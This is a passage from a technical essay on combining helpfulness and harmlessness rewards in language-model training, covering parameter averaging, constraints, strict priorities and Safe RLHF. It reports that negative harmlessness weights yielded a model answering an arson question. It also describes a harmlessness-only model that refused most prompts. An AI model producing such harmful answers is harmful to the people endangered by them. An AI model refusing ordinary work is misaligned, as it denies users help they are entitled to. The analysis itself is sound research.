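The weighted sum is 1 for A and B and 1.5 for C, so training on it would give the compromise response C a probability of 0.45, the same as the geometric mean does. Choosing a model at random gives C only 0.35, because neither model gives it more than that. With β = 0.1, the geometric mean produces C about 99% of the time, and the random choice produces it less than 1% of the time.

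Random choice is a different rule of aggregation. The probability of a response is then π₀ times the weighted average of exp(rᵢ/β)/Zᵢ, which makes it the best policy for the reward

β · log( w₁·exp(r₁/β)/Z₁ + … + wₙ·exp(rₙ/β)/Zₙ ).

This is a smooth version of the maximum. A response scores high if it does very well on any one objective, however badly it does on the others. Few developers would choose that reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, since dangerously detailed answers and blanket refusals would both score higher than a careful answer.

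### Where the equivalence breaks down

Real models don't reach their optima. Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most a multiple of the largest error in any model's log probabilities. A direct calculation shows, more simply, that if no log probability is off by more than ε, those of the geometric mean are off by at most 2ε, and the penalised objective is within 2βε of the best possible.

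The difficulty is that ε covers every response, including those a model almost never gives. In the example with β = 0.1, each model should give C a probability of 0.67%. If each gave it 0.01% instead, neither model's own behaviour would change noticeably, but the geometric mean would give C about 52% of the time instead of 99%. Training rarely samples such responses, so it does little to correct their probabilities.

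Without a penalty, the information is lost altogether. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four responses. The first scores 1 on one reward and −1 on the other, and the second does the reverse. Of the remaining two, one scores 0.5 on both rewards and the other 0. An unpenalised model trained on either reward always gives the response that scores 1 on it. The two policies are therefore the same whichever of the remaining responses is the good compromise, so no way of combining them can reliably find it. Anyone who trains single-reward models with β at zero, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, can't count on recovering the weighted-sum policy from them.

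Another gap is that the derivation concerns whole responses, while the method works token by token. Suppose a response can open in two ways, and both models use each opening half the time. After the first opening, they agree on the rest. After the second, each gives 99% to its own continuation and 1% to the other model's. The geometric mean over whole responses uses the first opening 83% of the time, because any response with the second has a very low probability under one of the models. Combining next-token probabilities gives each opening 50%, because the models agree on the openings and those probabilities don't reflect their later disagreement. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working at the token level may degrade performance.

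### What averaging parameters approximates

Averaging parameters is one step further from the weighted sum. A network computes a number for each possible next token, then exponentiates and rescales these numbers to get probabilities. Averaging the numbers from two models is equivalent to taking a geometric mean of their probabilities, up to rescaling. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters averages these numbers exactly, as Shi and colleagues note. If they differ elsewhere but remain close, the result is approximately the same, because the numbers change almost in proportion to the parameters. When the changes are very small, even choosing one of the models at random gives nearly the same policy, so the choice of method matters only once training has changed the models substantially.

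Interpolating the models' parameters is not guaranteed to produce the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards, and Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases no coefficients do. Averaging can fail even when two models behave identically. If part of a network multiplies its input by a·b, then a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 give the same output, but their average, a = b = 0, gives zero. Starting every copy from the same pretrained model makes such failures unlikely, and Rame and colleagues regard the shared start as essential.

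Even when the best policy is an average of the separately trained models, its coefficients may differ from the weights on the rewards. Suppose a network has one parameter θ, and its average scores are −θ² on the first reward and −4(θ − 1)² on the second. Training on each reward alone gives θ = 0 and θ = 1. The equally weighted sum is highest at θ = 0.8, so the second model's coefficient should be 0.8, not 0.5, because the second reward falls off more steeply around its optimum.

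With many parameters, the steepness ratio can differ from one parameter to the next, so that no single coefficient is right for all of them. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting shortfall for quadratic rewards. Suppose each model beats the other by one point on the reward it was trained on, and the two rewards are weighted equally. The best average of the models then falls short of the true optimum by at most about 0.03 points if the steepness ratios go no higher than 2, and by at most 0.17 if they go up to 10.

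### Comparisons with training on the sum

In the original experiments, averaging often came close to weighted-sum training. Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's set of trade-offs and an ideal point, so a lower score is better. On news articles, the averaged models scored 0.367 and weighted-sum training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the averaged models did slightly better, scoring 1.176 against 1.186. They found that averaging works less well when the rewards conflict, probably because training then moves the models further apart.

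Averaging did much worse on helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict more than completeness and accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a public safety dataset in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025). Training on only one reward produced extreme models.

| Model | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Trained on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
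| Trained on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 |

The second model refused most prompts. Choosing between the two at random would average about 1.2 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, worse than the starting model on both. Li and colleagues averaged the two models' parameters with helpfulness coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and trained separate models on weighted sums with the same four weights. The trade-offs from weighted-sum training completely dominated those from averaging.

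P-GAPO, the paper's own method for following chosen weights, also dominated averaging. It beat the weighted sum at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. The paper used the same reward models for training and evaluation, so the comparison measures how well each method raises those scores, not whether people would prefer the responses.

For each objective, P-GAPO computes the gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises the objective fastest. It rescales each gradient to length one before adding them with the chosen weights, so it doesn't optimize a weighted sum of the objectives. With a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, the helpfulness part of a step has length 0.6 and the harmlessness part 0.4. Even if the two parts point in opposite directions, the step still raises helpfulness. With exact gradients and small steps, training would keep raising helpfulness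 until its gradient vanished, and the same is true for a weight of 0.9. The compromises that Li and colleagues found must therefore depend partly on training ending after two passes over the data. The weights control how fast each objective improves, but they don't set a fixed rate of exchange between objectives.

Shi and colleagues found that combining models' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters. With three equally weighted rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combining predictions gave a 12.8% higher overall reward. Training on the weighted sum still gave better trade-offs between harmlessness and humour, but required more computation. They also combined three models of different sizes, trained in different ways for coding, safety and general quality. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 55.7 on a reasoning test, compared with 49.4 for the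 best single model, but it scored 22.0 on coding, where the three models scored between 26.2 and 41.7. The derivation does not cover such models, because they lack a common starting point and penalty, so there is no reason to expect the weights to act as rates of exchange.

More recent work tries to improve averaging by choosing better coefficients. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) found that setting the coefficients equal to the user's weights fell short of the attainable weighted total by up to 24.7% in a summarisation task. They also found that the best coefficients differ between prompts. Their method trains small networks to choose the coefficients at each layer based on the text, and they report improvements of about 20% over other methods that let users adjust the trade-off.

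Coefficients can vary by prompt while the weights on the rewards stay fixed, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. The exact geometric mean uses the same weights for every prompt, and parameter averaging needs different coefficients only because it approximates that mean better on some prompts than on others. Kong and colleagues also offer Tchebycheff scalarization, which penalises the largest weighted shortfall. Expressing the user's preference this way, however, does change the aggregation rule.

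Another approach is to train a single model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that such a model's scores rise and fall steadily with the weights, and that it reaches better trade-offs than parameter averaging on several tasks. They also tested it on a simple game in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. Policies trained on weighted sums, with nine settings of the weights, gave results dominated by one activity, while the single model's results stayed close to the proportions in the weights. This does not show that the weighted sum failed, because the weights in a sum set the rate of exchange between fish and wood, and a weight of 0.7 on wood does not mean that 70% of the reward will come from wood.

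The method of He and colleagues also departs from the weighted sum, adding a penalty for the distance between the average scores and the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it treats 0.7 and 0.3 as target scores. A policy that scores 0.8 on both objectives is better on each than one that scores 0.7 and 0.3, but it incurs a larger penalty. If the penalty has a large enough coefficient, the method ranks the better policy lower. This violates Pareto preference, which a weighted sum with positive weights always satisfies.

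### Leaving the weights to users

All these methods make it practical for users to choose the weights. A user whose priorities change can adjust a coefficient instead of waiting for a new model. He and colleagues object that ordinary training commits everyone to one average preference chosen by the developer. Rame and colleagues add that engineers must otherwise settle trade-offs before anyone has seen their effects, and that the annotators behind the rewards are often a small group based mostly in the United States. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) goes further by treating the whole specification of objectives as something to set during text generation.

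Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, makes an economic argument that supports the same view. It considers a system that predicts whether something is true, for users who weigh errors differently. If missing a true case is four times as bad as a false alarm, a user should act whenever the probability is at least 0.2. If a false alarm is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8. A system trained for the first user might stop distinguishing a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9, since that user acts in both cases. The second user, who should act only at 0.9, cannot recover the difference. Gans proves that training without preferences and applying them afterwards is at least as good as building them into training for every user who maximises expected utility, provided that building them in makes additional information less valuable to the learner.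 This condition can fail for some common ways of weighting errors.

This argument applies imperfectly to language models trained on a single reward, because each has already been trained toward one objective. In the example with β = 0.1, both models had nearly stopped giving the compromise response. Separate reward models preserve more information, because they still give that response a score of 1.5 on each objective.

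Gans also shows that the conclusion can reverse when working out the right decision rule takes users much effort. This is a serious problem for weights, because their meaning depends on the units of the scores. A user who sets helpfulness to 0.7 cannot tell how much harm that setting would allow in exchange for a slightly fuller answer. Users would find it easier to choose between sample responses from several settings. Rame and colleagues select coefficients in a similar way, by testing the results on examples.

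User-chosen weights are consistent with Harsanyi's theorem. The theorem derives weights from one combined preference, so each user whose overall preference satisfies its premises has weights, and these can differ between users. Suppose three responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) for brevity and depth. One user has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another has the reverse. A single model trained with the average weights gives both users the third response, which each values at 6, while separate settings give each user a response they value at 8. For objectives like these, the developer has no reason to look for one correct set of weights.

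The case is weaker for harmlessness, because the person who chooses the weight may not be the person harmed. Someone who wants to poison a neighbour would set the harmlessness weight to zero or below. Shi and colleagues found that their method also works with negative weights, so it can produce harmful answers without a model trained to be harmful. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model enthusiastically answered a question about setting fire to a house.

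Rame and colleagues accept that personalisation needs limits, partly because it could reinforce users' biases and narrow the information they see. A developer could let users choose freely among styles while fixing a minimum weight on harmlessness. But the weighted sum still trades harmlessness against helpfulness, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can outweigh any amount of harm. To guarantee a level of safety whatever the user chooses, the developer has to limit harm directly.

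## Constraints and strict priorities

Developers have two main ways to limit harm directly. With a constraint, they set a minimum for average safety and look for the most helpful policy that meets it. With a strict, or lexical, priority, they compare policies on safety first and consider helpfulness only to break ties, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letters only when their first letters match. Both methods conflict with the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem, but a constraint conflicts with more of them.

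### A minimum for average safety

Write s(π) and h(π) for a policy's average safety and helpfulness scores. The developer chooses a limit c and solves

maximise h(π) subject to s(π) ≥ c.

This identifies a best policy but does not rank the others, and training rarely finds the best one. Skalse and Abate therefore extend the constraint to a ranking of all policies. If two policies both reach c, the more helpful one ranks higher. Otherwise, the safer one does.

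Suppose the limit is 0.9. Policy p scores 0.95 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, and policy q scores 0.85 and 0.9. A third policy, n, scores 1.0 and 0.5, and the developer considers mixing it evenly with either p or q.

| Policy | Safety | Helpfulness | Reaches 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.95 | 0.5 | Yes |
| q | 0.85 | 0.9 | No |
| Half p, half n | 0.975 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half q, half n | 0.925 | 0.7 | Yes |

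Before mixing, p ranks above q because q misses the limit. When each is mixed with n, both mixtures reach the limit, and the one with q ranks higher because it is more helpful. This reversal violates independence, which requires the order to stay the same. It happens because n exceeds the limit by 0.1, which more than offsets q's shortfall of 0.05.

Continuity fails too. If we mix two policies that both score 0.9 for helpfulness but score 0.95 and 0.5 for safety, every mixture also scores 0.9 for helpfulness. A mixture ranks below p if its safety is under 0.9 and above p otherwise, so no mixture is exactly as good as p.

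The ranking satisfies Pareto indifference, since it uses only the average scores. It also satisfies Pareto preference, because a policy that is better on both objectives always ranks higher. It fails strong Pareto, because safety above the limit doesn't affect the ranking, so a policy that scores 0.99 and 0.5 ties with p. A developer who ranks policies this way can therefore agree with Harsanyi about how the objectives relate to the overall goal, but disagree that the overall goal has to maximise expected utility.

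### Safety first, helpfulness on ties

A strict priority on average scores keeps more of Harsanyi's premises. It is complete and transitive, and it satisfies Pareto indifference, strong Pareto and independence. Independence holds because mixing two policies with the same third policy shrinks the difference between them on every objective by the same factor, so the safer policy remains safer and a tie on safety remains a tie.

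Only continuity fails, the axiom that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes as demanding a break-even point between better and worse outcomes. Consider three policies:

| Policy | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 |

A ranks above B, and B ranks above C. But any mixture of A and C with some chance of C has an average safety below 0.9, so it ranks below B. No mixture of A and C is therefore exactly as good as B. A developer with this preference would choose B over a gamble that gives C with a one-in-a-billion chance and A otherwise.

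Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function reproduces either ranking, except in some degenerate cases. Their version of Harsanyi's theorem implies that if one did, some weighted sum of the two rewards would too. Under strict priority, the more helpful of two equally safe policies must rank higher, so helpfulness needs a positive weight. But then a large enough gain in helpfulness outweighs a small enough loss of safety, which strict priority forbids. Under a constraint, safety should make no difference among policies that reach the limit, and helpfulness should make no difference among those that miss it, so each weight would have to be zero in one region and positive in the other, which is impossible for a fixed weight.

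The exceptions are cases in which one of the objectives never affects the result. Strict priority reduces to a single reward if each lower-priority reward either scores all policies the same or ranks them in the same order as the top-priority reward or in exactly the reverse order, because it then never breaks a tie. A constraint reduces to a single reward if no policy reaches the limit, if every policy does, or if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. None of these conditions is likely to hold for helpfulness and safety.

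These results concern the ranking of all policies. A large enough weight on safety does select the same best policy as strict priority if there are finitely many prompts and possible responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The weighted sum may still rank other policies differently. With a weight of 1,000 on safety and 1 on helpfulness, for example, a gain of 0.4 in helpfulness outweighs a loss of 0.0003 in safety, whereas strict priority would favor the safer policy.

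### Safe RLHF

Constraints have been part of language model training since 2023. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Crowdworkers compared pairs of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. They also labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories.

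From these judgements, the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, where a higher cost means a more harmful response. They trained the cost model on the safety labels as well as the comparisons, so that a cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe. A limit needs a meaningful zero because scores learned from comparisons alone include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A limit of 0.9 on such scores would be strict for some prompts and lax for others.

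The researchers wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They required only that the average cost plus a chosen margin be zero or less. To enforce the limit, they trained the policy on

R(x, y) − λ·C(x, y),

where R is the helpfulness reward, C is the cost and λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets the price of breaking the limit. Training alternates between the policy and λ. When the average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and when it is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

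After three rounds of data collection and training, the share of responses to the researchers' test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B. Besides applying the constraint, the researchers used new comparisons in each round and, from the second round on, attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

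Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave better compromises, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting models inferior to the one trained with the moving multiplier.

### The weight that a constraint implies

That result is puzzling, because the solution to the constrained problem also maximises a weighted sum with a fixed weight. The attainable set is convex, so the hyperplane argument for efficient policies applies here too. If the weight on helpfulness is 1, the weight λ on safety is the rate at which the best policy would lose average helpfulness for each extra point of average safety at the limit. If that rate jumps at the limit, λ can take any value between the lower and the higher rate. The argument requires some policy whose average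 safety is above the limit. With a KL penalty, the argument applies to helpfulness minus the penalty.

Some fixed weight should therefore have matched Safe RLHF if both had been trained to the optimum. The researchers may not have tried the right value, such as 3. Or changing the weight during training may help, for instance by penalizing harm heavily at first and less later. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The argument also depends on training being able to find the exact best policy, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) cautions that large neural networks may be unable to reach it.

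A constraint changes how the developer chooses the weight. The developer sets the limit, and the weight depends on that limit and on the training prompts. Suppose most prompts have a response that scores 1 on both objectives, but two kinds are risky. On chemistry prompts, full details score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and an answer that leaves out the dangerous quantities scores 0.8 and 1. On weapons prompts, full details again score 1 and 0, and the only safe response is a refusal, which scores 0 and 1. Gaining a point of safety therefore means losing 0.2 points of helpfulness on chemistry prompts and a whole point on weapons prompts. The best policy makes its chemistry answers safe before it refuses any weapons prompts.

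| Share of chemistry and weapons prompts | Weight on safety with a limit of 0.85 | Weight on safety with a limit of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% each | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4% each | 0 | 0.2 |

When chemistry and weapons prompts each make up 10% of the total and the limit is 0.95, the policy has to refuse half of the weapons prompts. If the developer adds ordinary prompts until each risky kind makes up only 4%, the policy can meet the same limit by changing three-quarters of its chemistry answers, and it gives full details on every weapons prompt, even though nothing about weapons has changed. Under Harsanyi's premises, the weight on safety and the answers would both have stayed the same.

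### When the limit is too easy to meet

A constraint also stops rewarding further safety once the policy is safer than the constraint requires. Li and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Mistral-7B, the model they also used to test parameter averaging.

| Model | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Share of responses scored as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
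| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

GAPO, the researchers' own method, rescales the gradients of the helpfulness and harmlessness objectives and looks for updates that improve both. Safe RLHF made the model more helpful but hardly changed its harmlessness. The researchers suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting the harmlessness limit, so the weight on harmlessness fell rapidly and training neglected it. They did not report measurements of the weight that would confirm this.

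If they are right, the constraint worked as designed, but its limit was too loose. The harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed, so the average cost after Safe RLHF was −1.83. That is on the safe side of zero, even though the cost model scored almost a third of the responses as harmful, because very safe responses offset the harmful ones in the average. A stricter limit would have kept the weight higher.

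*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical test after training, because a model can appear to meet the limit by luck. The test applies the limit to an upper confidence bound on the average cost instead of the average itself. For example, if 400 test responses had an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2, the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 0.06. This is above the limit of zero, so the model would fail. With 10,000 responses and the same average and standard deviation, the bound would be about −0.07 and the model would pass. The researchers used the method on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it produced safe models with high probability.

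A statistical test makes the average more trustworthy, but safe responses can still offset harmful ones. RAD, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes, addresses this by constraining the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trades off reward against cost during text generation.

Other work tries to simplify constrained training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for the memory and computation it uses to train a reward model, a cost model and a policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. In principle, the constrained solution is still optimal if the penalty applies only to the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit and its rate is at least λ. The developer then has to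 choose a high enough rate but does not need to find the exact weight.

### Llama 2's switch between scores

A developer can also apply a rule to each response before averaging. Such a rule, like OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety, is compatible with expected utility but violates Pareto indifference.

Meta used a rule of this kind for its Llama 2 chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). The developers tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe responses. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. The developers then transformed and rescaled this reward, which did not change the order of the responses.

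Pareto indifference fails for two lotteries over answers to an untagged prompt, with scores written as (safety, helpfulness). The first is an even chance of (0.1, 0.1) or (0.9, 0.9), and the second is an even chance of (0.1, 0.9) or (0.9, 0.1). Both have average safety and helpfulness scores of 0.5. Before the transformation, the rule gives the first lottery an average reward of 0.5 and the second an average of 0.1, because helpfulness adds nothing to the reward of an unsafe answer.

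Near the threshold, the switch can give a safer response a lower reward, so it does not give safety strict priority. Suppose one response scores 0.14 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness, and another scores 0.16 and 0.10. The first is below the threshold, so its reward is its safety score, 0.14. The second is above the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.10. The second response gets the lower reward even though it is both safer and more helpful, so the rule also violates Pareto preference. Adding the helpfulness score to the safety score above the threshold, instead of replacing it, would avoid this.

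The threshold also missed many unsafe responses. On Meta's safety test set, it flagged only 55% of them, although 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that it missed was judged on helpfulness alone. The finished model did well. In comparisons of helpfulness, human evaluators preferred the largest version to ChatGPT 36% of the time and rated the two equal 31.5% of the time. But Meta did not compare the switch with a weighted sum, so this result is not evidence that either method is better.

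### Rewards that depend on other rewards

Liu and colleagues describe a rule that avoids the reversal. One reward counts only if another, more important reward reaches a threshold, and the more important reward always counts. In the experiments on mathematics problems, their models received the length reward only when the answer was correct. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO:

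| Benchmark | Accuracy: ordinary length reward | Accuracy: conditioned length reward | Too long: ordinary length reward | Too long: conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |
| AMC | 84.0% | 85.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Olympiad | 59.7% | 60.8% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| MATH | 93.9% | 93.9% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Conditioning raised accuracy on the first three benchmarks, but it also increased the number of answers over the length limit on all four. The increase in overlong answers was larger with GRPO. Accuracy on AIME rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Conditioning also made the weight on length more useful, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, which it had not done with the ordinary length reward.

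The arithmetic of the rewards helps explain these results. Suppose that a long attempt at a hard problem succeeds 20% of the time and a short one succeeds 5% of the time, and that both rewards have a weight of 1. With the ordinary length reward, the long attempt averages 0.20 and the short one averages 1.05, because a short answer is rewarded even when it is wrong. With the conditioned reward, the long attempt still averages 0.20, but the short one averages only 0.10. Longer reasoning now gets a higher average reward whenever it more than doubles the chance of success.

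A strict ranking of responses can become a trade-off between policies. Under the conditioned reward, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, regardless of length. But a policy that always gives short answers and is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 1.2, while a policy that always gives long, correct answers gets 1. A developer who wanted accuracy to have strict priority would choose the second policy.

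Liu and colleagues tested conditioned rewards on mathematics and programming, not on safety. Their method should transfer best to objectives with a clear test, such as whether an answer is correct. A safety score near its threshold is less certain, and a small error in it can add or remove the entire helpfulness reward.

### Whether safety should ever be traded

Bao and colleagues object that in a weighted sum, a high score on one objective can hide a critical violation of another, and they call for constraints or strict priorities where the stakes are high. This is a serious problem for raw reward-model scores, because they have no maximum. If the scores have a maximum, a large enough weight on safety prevents the problem for any single response, so the objection applies mainly to adding unbounded scores.

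*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends strict priority more generally. Under a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of a lower good can equal any amount of a higher one. In the paper's examples, an instruction to shut down takes priority over whatever task a robot is performing, and a robot refuses to fetch coffee if doing so would violate the rule against killing. These examples are persuasive because little is lost when the lower-priority good is given up. The paper also places helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness at the same level, as moral instructions that rank above users' instructions, so its hierarchy does not settle conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness.

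When a lot of helpfulness is at stake, strict priority is much less attractive. It ranks a policy with a safety score of 0.9991 and a helpfulness score of 0.1 above one that scores 0.9990 and 0.9. Averages calculated to several decimal places almost never tie, so helpfulness would almost never count, and an error in the last decimal place of the safety score could decide the ranking. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the model trained only on harmlessness had the highest harmlessness score, so strict priority would rank it first, although it refused most prompts.

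The ranking becomes inconsistent if small differences in safety, such as those below 0.007, count as ties.

| Policy | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.900 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.895 | 0.2 |
| F | 0.890 | 0.3 |

E ranks above D and F ranks above E, because each pair ties on safety and the more helpful policy wins. But D ranks above F, because D is safer by 0.010, which is too large a difference to count as a tie. The ranking is therefore not transitive.

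Methods that aim at strict priority usually approximate it. *SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness first and helpfulness second, but considers it infeasible to optimise harmlessness fully before starting on helpfulness. Instead, it fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse responses that reflect the priority. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes a training method for a primary objective and auxiliary ones, with safety as the primary objective in some settings. It urges developers to define the order of objectives carefully and to check that the order reflects what they need.

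A large but finite weight on serious harm seems to describe what most developers want better than strict priority does. Any model that answers questions has some chance of giving a dangerous answer, so a developer who gave safety strict priority would release only a model that refused everything. Developers who release something more useful have accepted some risk in exchange for helpfulness, even if they haven't quantified it. A weight makes this tradeoff explicit and is compatible with all of Harsanyi's premises. The main advantage of a limit is that it may be easier to set. A developer may know roughly the highest rate of dangerous answers they would accept but have no idea how many good answers would make up for one dangerous one.

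### Hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, combines "root-level" rules, which take strict priority, with a larger set of defaults that users or developers can override (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the root-level rules are mostly prohibitions, and that no user or developer can override them. For example, a model asked for help making a bomb should put the safety rule first. It should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it, despite a default policy against abuse.

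This strictly orders instructions by authority, which is different from strictly putting safety above helpfulness. In the roast example, the user's request takes priority over a default meant to prevent harm. The hard rules also apply to what the model does in a particular conversation, and they do not determine how to compare two models that both occasionally break a rule.

Training has to make that comparison, and with OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety as the reward, it does so by weighing. A response with a severe violation scores zero for safety, so it gets no reward however helpful it is, as a hard rule would require. But the policy's value is its average reward over responses. If a change in training turns 1% of responses from perfect answers into severe violations, the average falls by only 0.01, and a gain of slightly more than 0.01 in the helpfulness of the other, fully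 safe responses offsets the loss.

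## Averages over prompts and users

OpenAI's reward multiplies the helpfulness and safety scores of each response and then averages the products. A developer could instead average each score over all the responses and then multiply the two averages. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it can change which policy scores highest under other rules.

### Combining before or after averaging

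Let r be the vector of scores and f the rule that turns it into one number. Economists call the rule ex ante if it applies to a policy's expected scores, f(E[r]), and ex post if it applies to each outcome before averaging, E[f(r)]. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls the first quantity the scalarised expected returns and the second the expected scalarised returns.

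Suppose f is the lower of two scores, helpfulness and safety. An alternating policy gives full but unsafe answers to half the prompts, scoring (1, 0), and refuses the rest, scoring (0, 1). A steady policy scores (0.4, 0.4) on every prompt.

| Policy | Average scores | Ex ante: lower of the averages | Ex post: average of the lower scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Steady | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

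*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example with a product. It suggests using the ex ante order when the same person uses a policy many times, because the results accumulate, and the ex post order when the policy serves a different person each time. A drug policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects, and the next patient neither, may look excellent on average, but each patient would probably find the treatment undesirable. Hayes and colleagues apply the same test to commuting. If an employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, but if the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time.

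The two orders also differ in how hard they are to train with. When rewards arrive over many steps, ex post rules are harder, because the value of the next reward depends on what the agent has already collected. This invalidates the Bellman equation that many algorithms rely on. For a language model whose reward models score only the finished response, an ex post rule is easy to train with, because f(r) is an ordinary reward.

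Ex ante rules are harder for language models. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, point out that standard algorithms such as PPO and GRPO do not directly handle objectives that are non-linear in the policy. Their solution is to replace the objective with a linear approximation at each step. One of the rules they consider is a smooth version of the minimum,

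−(1/γ) · log( w₁·exp(−γR₁) + … + wₙ·exp(−γRₙ) ),

where Rᵢ is the average score on objective i and a larger γ brings the rule closer to the strict minimum. If the Rᵢ are plain expected scores, the linear approximation is a weighted sum in which objective i has a weight proportional to wᵢ·exp(−γRᵢ). With γ = 10, equal wᵢ and averages of 0.5 and 0.3, the lagging objective gets 88% of the weight. Training on an ex ante rule therefore amounts to training on a weighted sum whose weights follow the policy's current averages.

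### What each order gives up

Ranking policies by the lower of their two averages respects agreement between the objectives. If one policy has a higher average than another on both objectives, its lower average is higher too. But like the product of averages in the bargaining example, this rule violates independence, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) each get 0 and an even mixture of them gets 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function can reproduce this ranking, except when one objective has the lowest expected total under every policy.

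An unpleasant consequence of the violation is that the best answer to one prompt depends on how the policy answers unrelated prompts. Suppose a policy refuses half of all prompts, scoring (0, 1), and the developer must choose between unsafe answers at (1, 0) and middling ones at (0.4, 0.4) for the other half. The averages are (0.5, 0.5) with the unsafe answers and (0.2, 0.7) with the middling ones. The ex ante minimum is higher with the unsafe answers because refusals elsewhere have already raised average safety.

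Applying the minimum to each response avoids this and, like OpenAI's product, satisfies all four vNM axioms. But it violates Pareto preference, because it ranks the steady policy above the alternating one even though the alternating policy has a higher average on both objectives.

The same thing can happen under any ex post rule that is not a weighted sum plus a constant, if all lotteries over responses are available. By Harsanyi's theorem, such a rule violates Pareto indifference, so it prefers some lottery q to another lottery p even though both have the same average on every score. As in Mennen's argument, adding a tiny chance of an excellent response to p and of a terrible one to q makes p better on every average, but the rule still prefers q.

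Only a weighted sum both satisfies independence and respects agreement in expected scores. For a developer who finds the sum unacceptable, the ex post order seems the better choice. Agreement in expected scores matters only if those averages capture what the developer cares about, and they don't if the objectives interact or the scores are not utilities. It is harder to accept that the ex ante order ranks the alternating policy above the steady one, even though, by the developer's own rule, every response of the alternating policy is worth 0 and every response of the steady policy is worth 0.4.

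### Diamond's objection and the ex post reply

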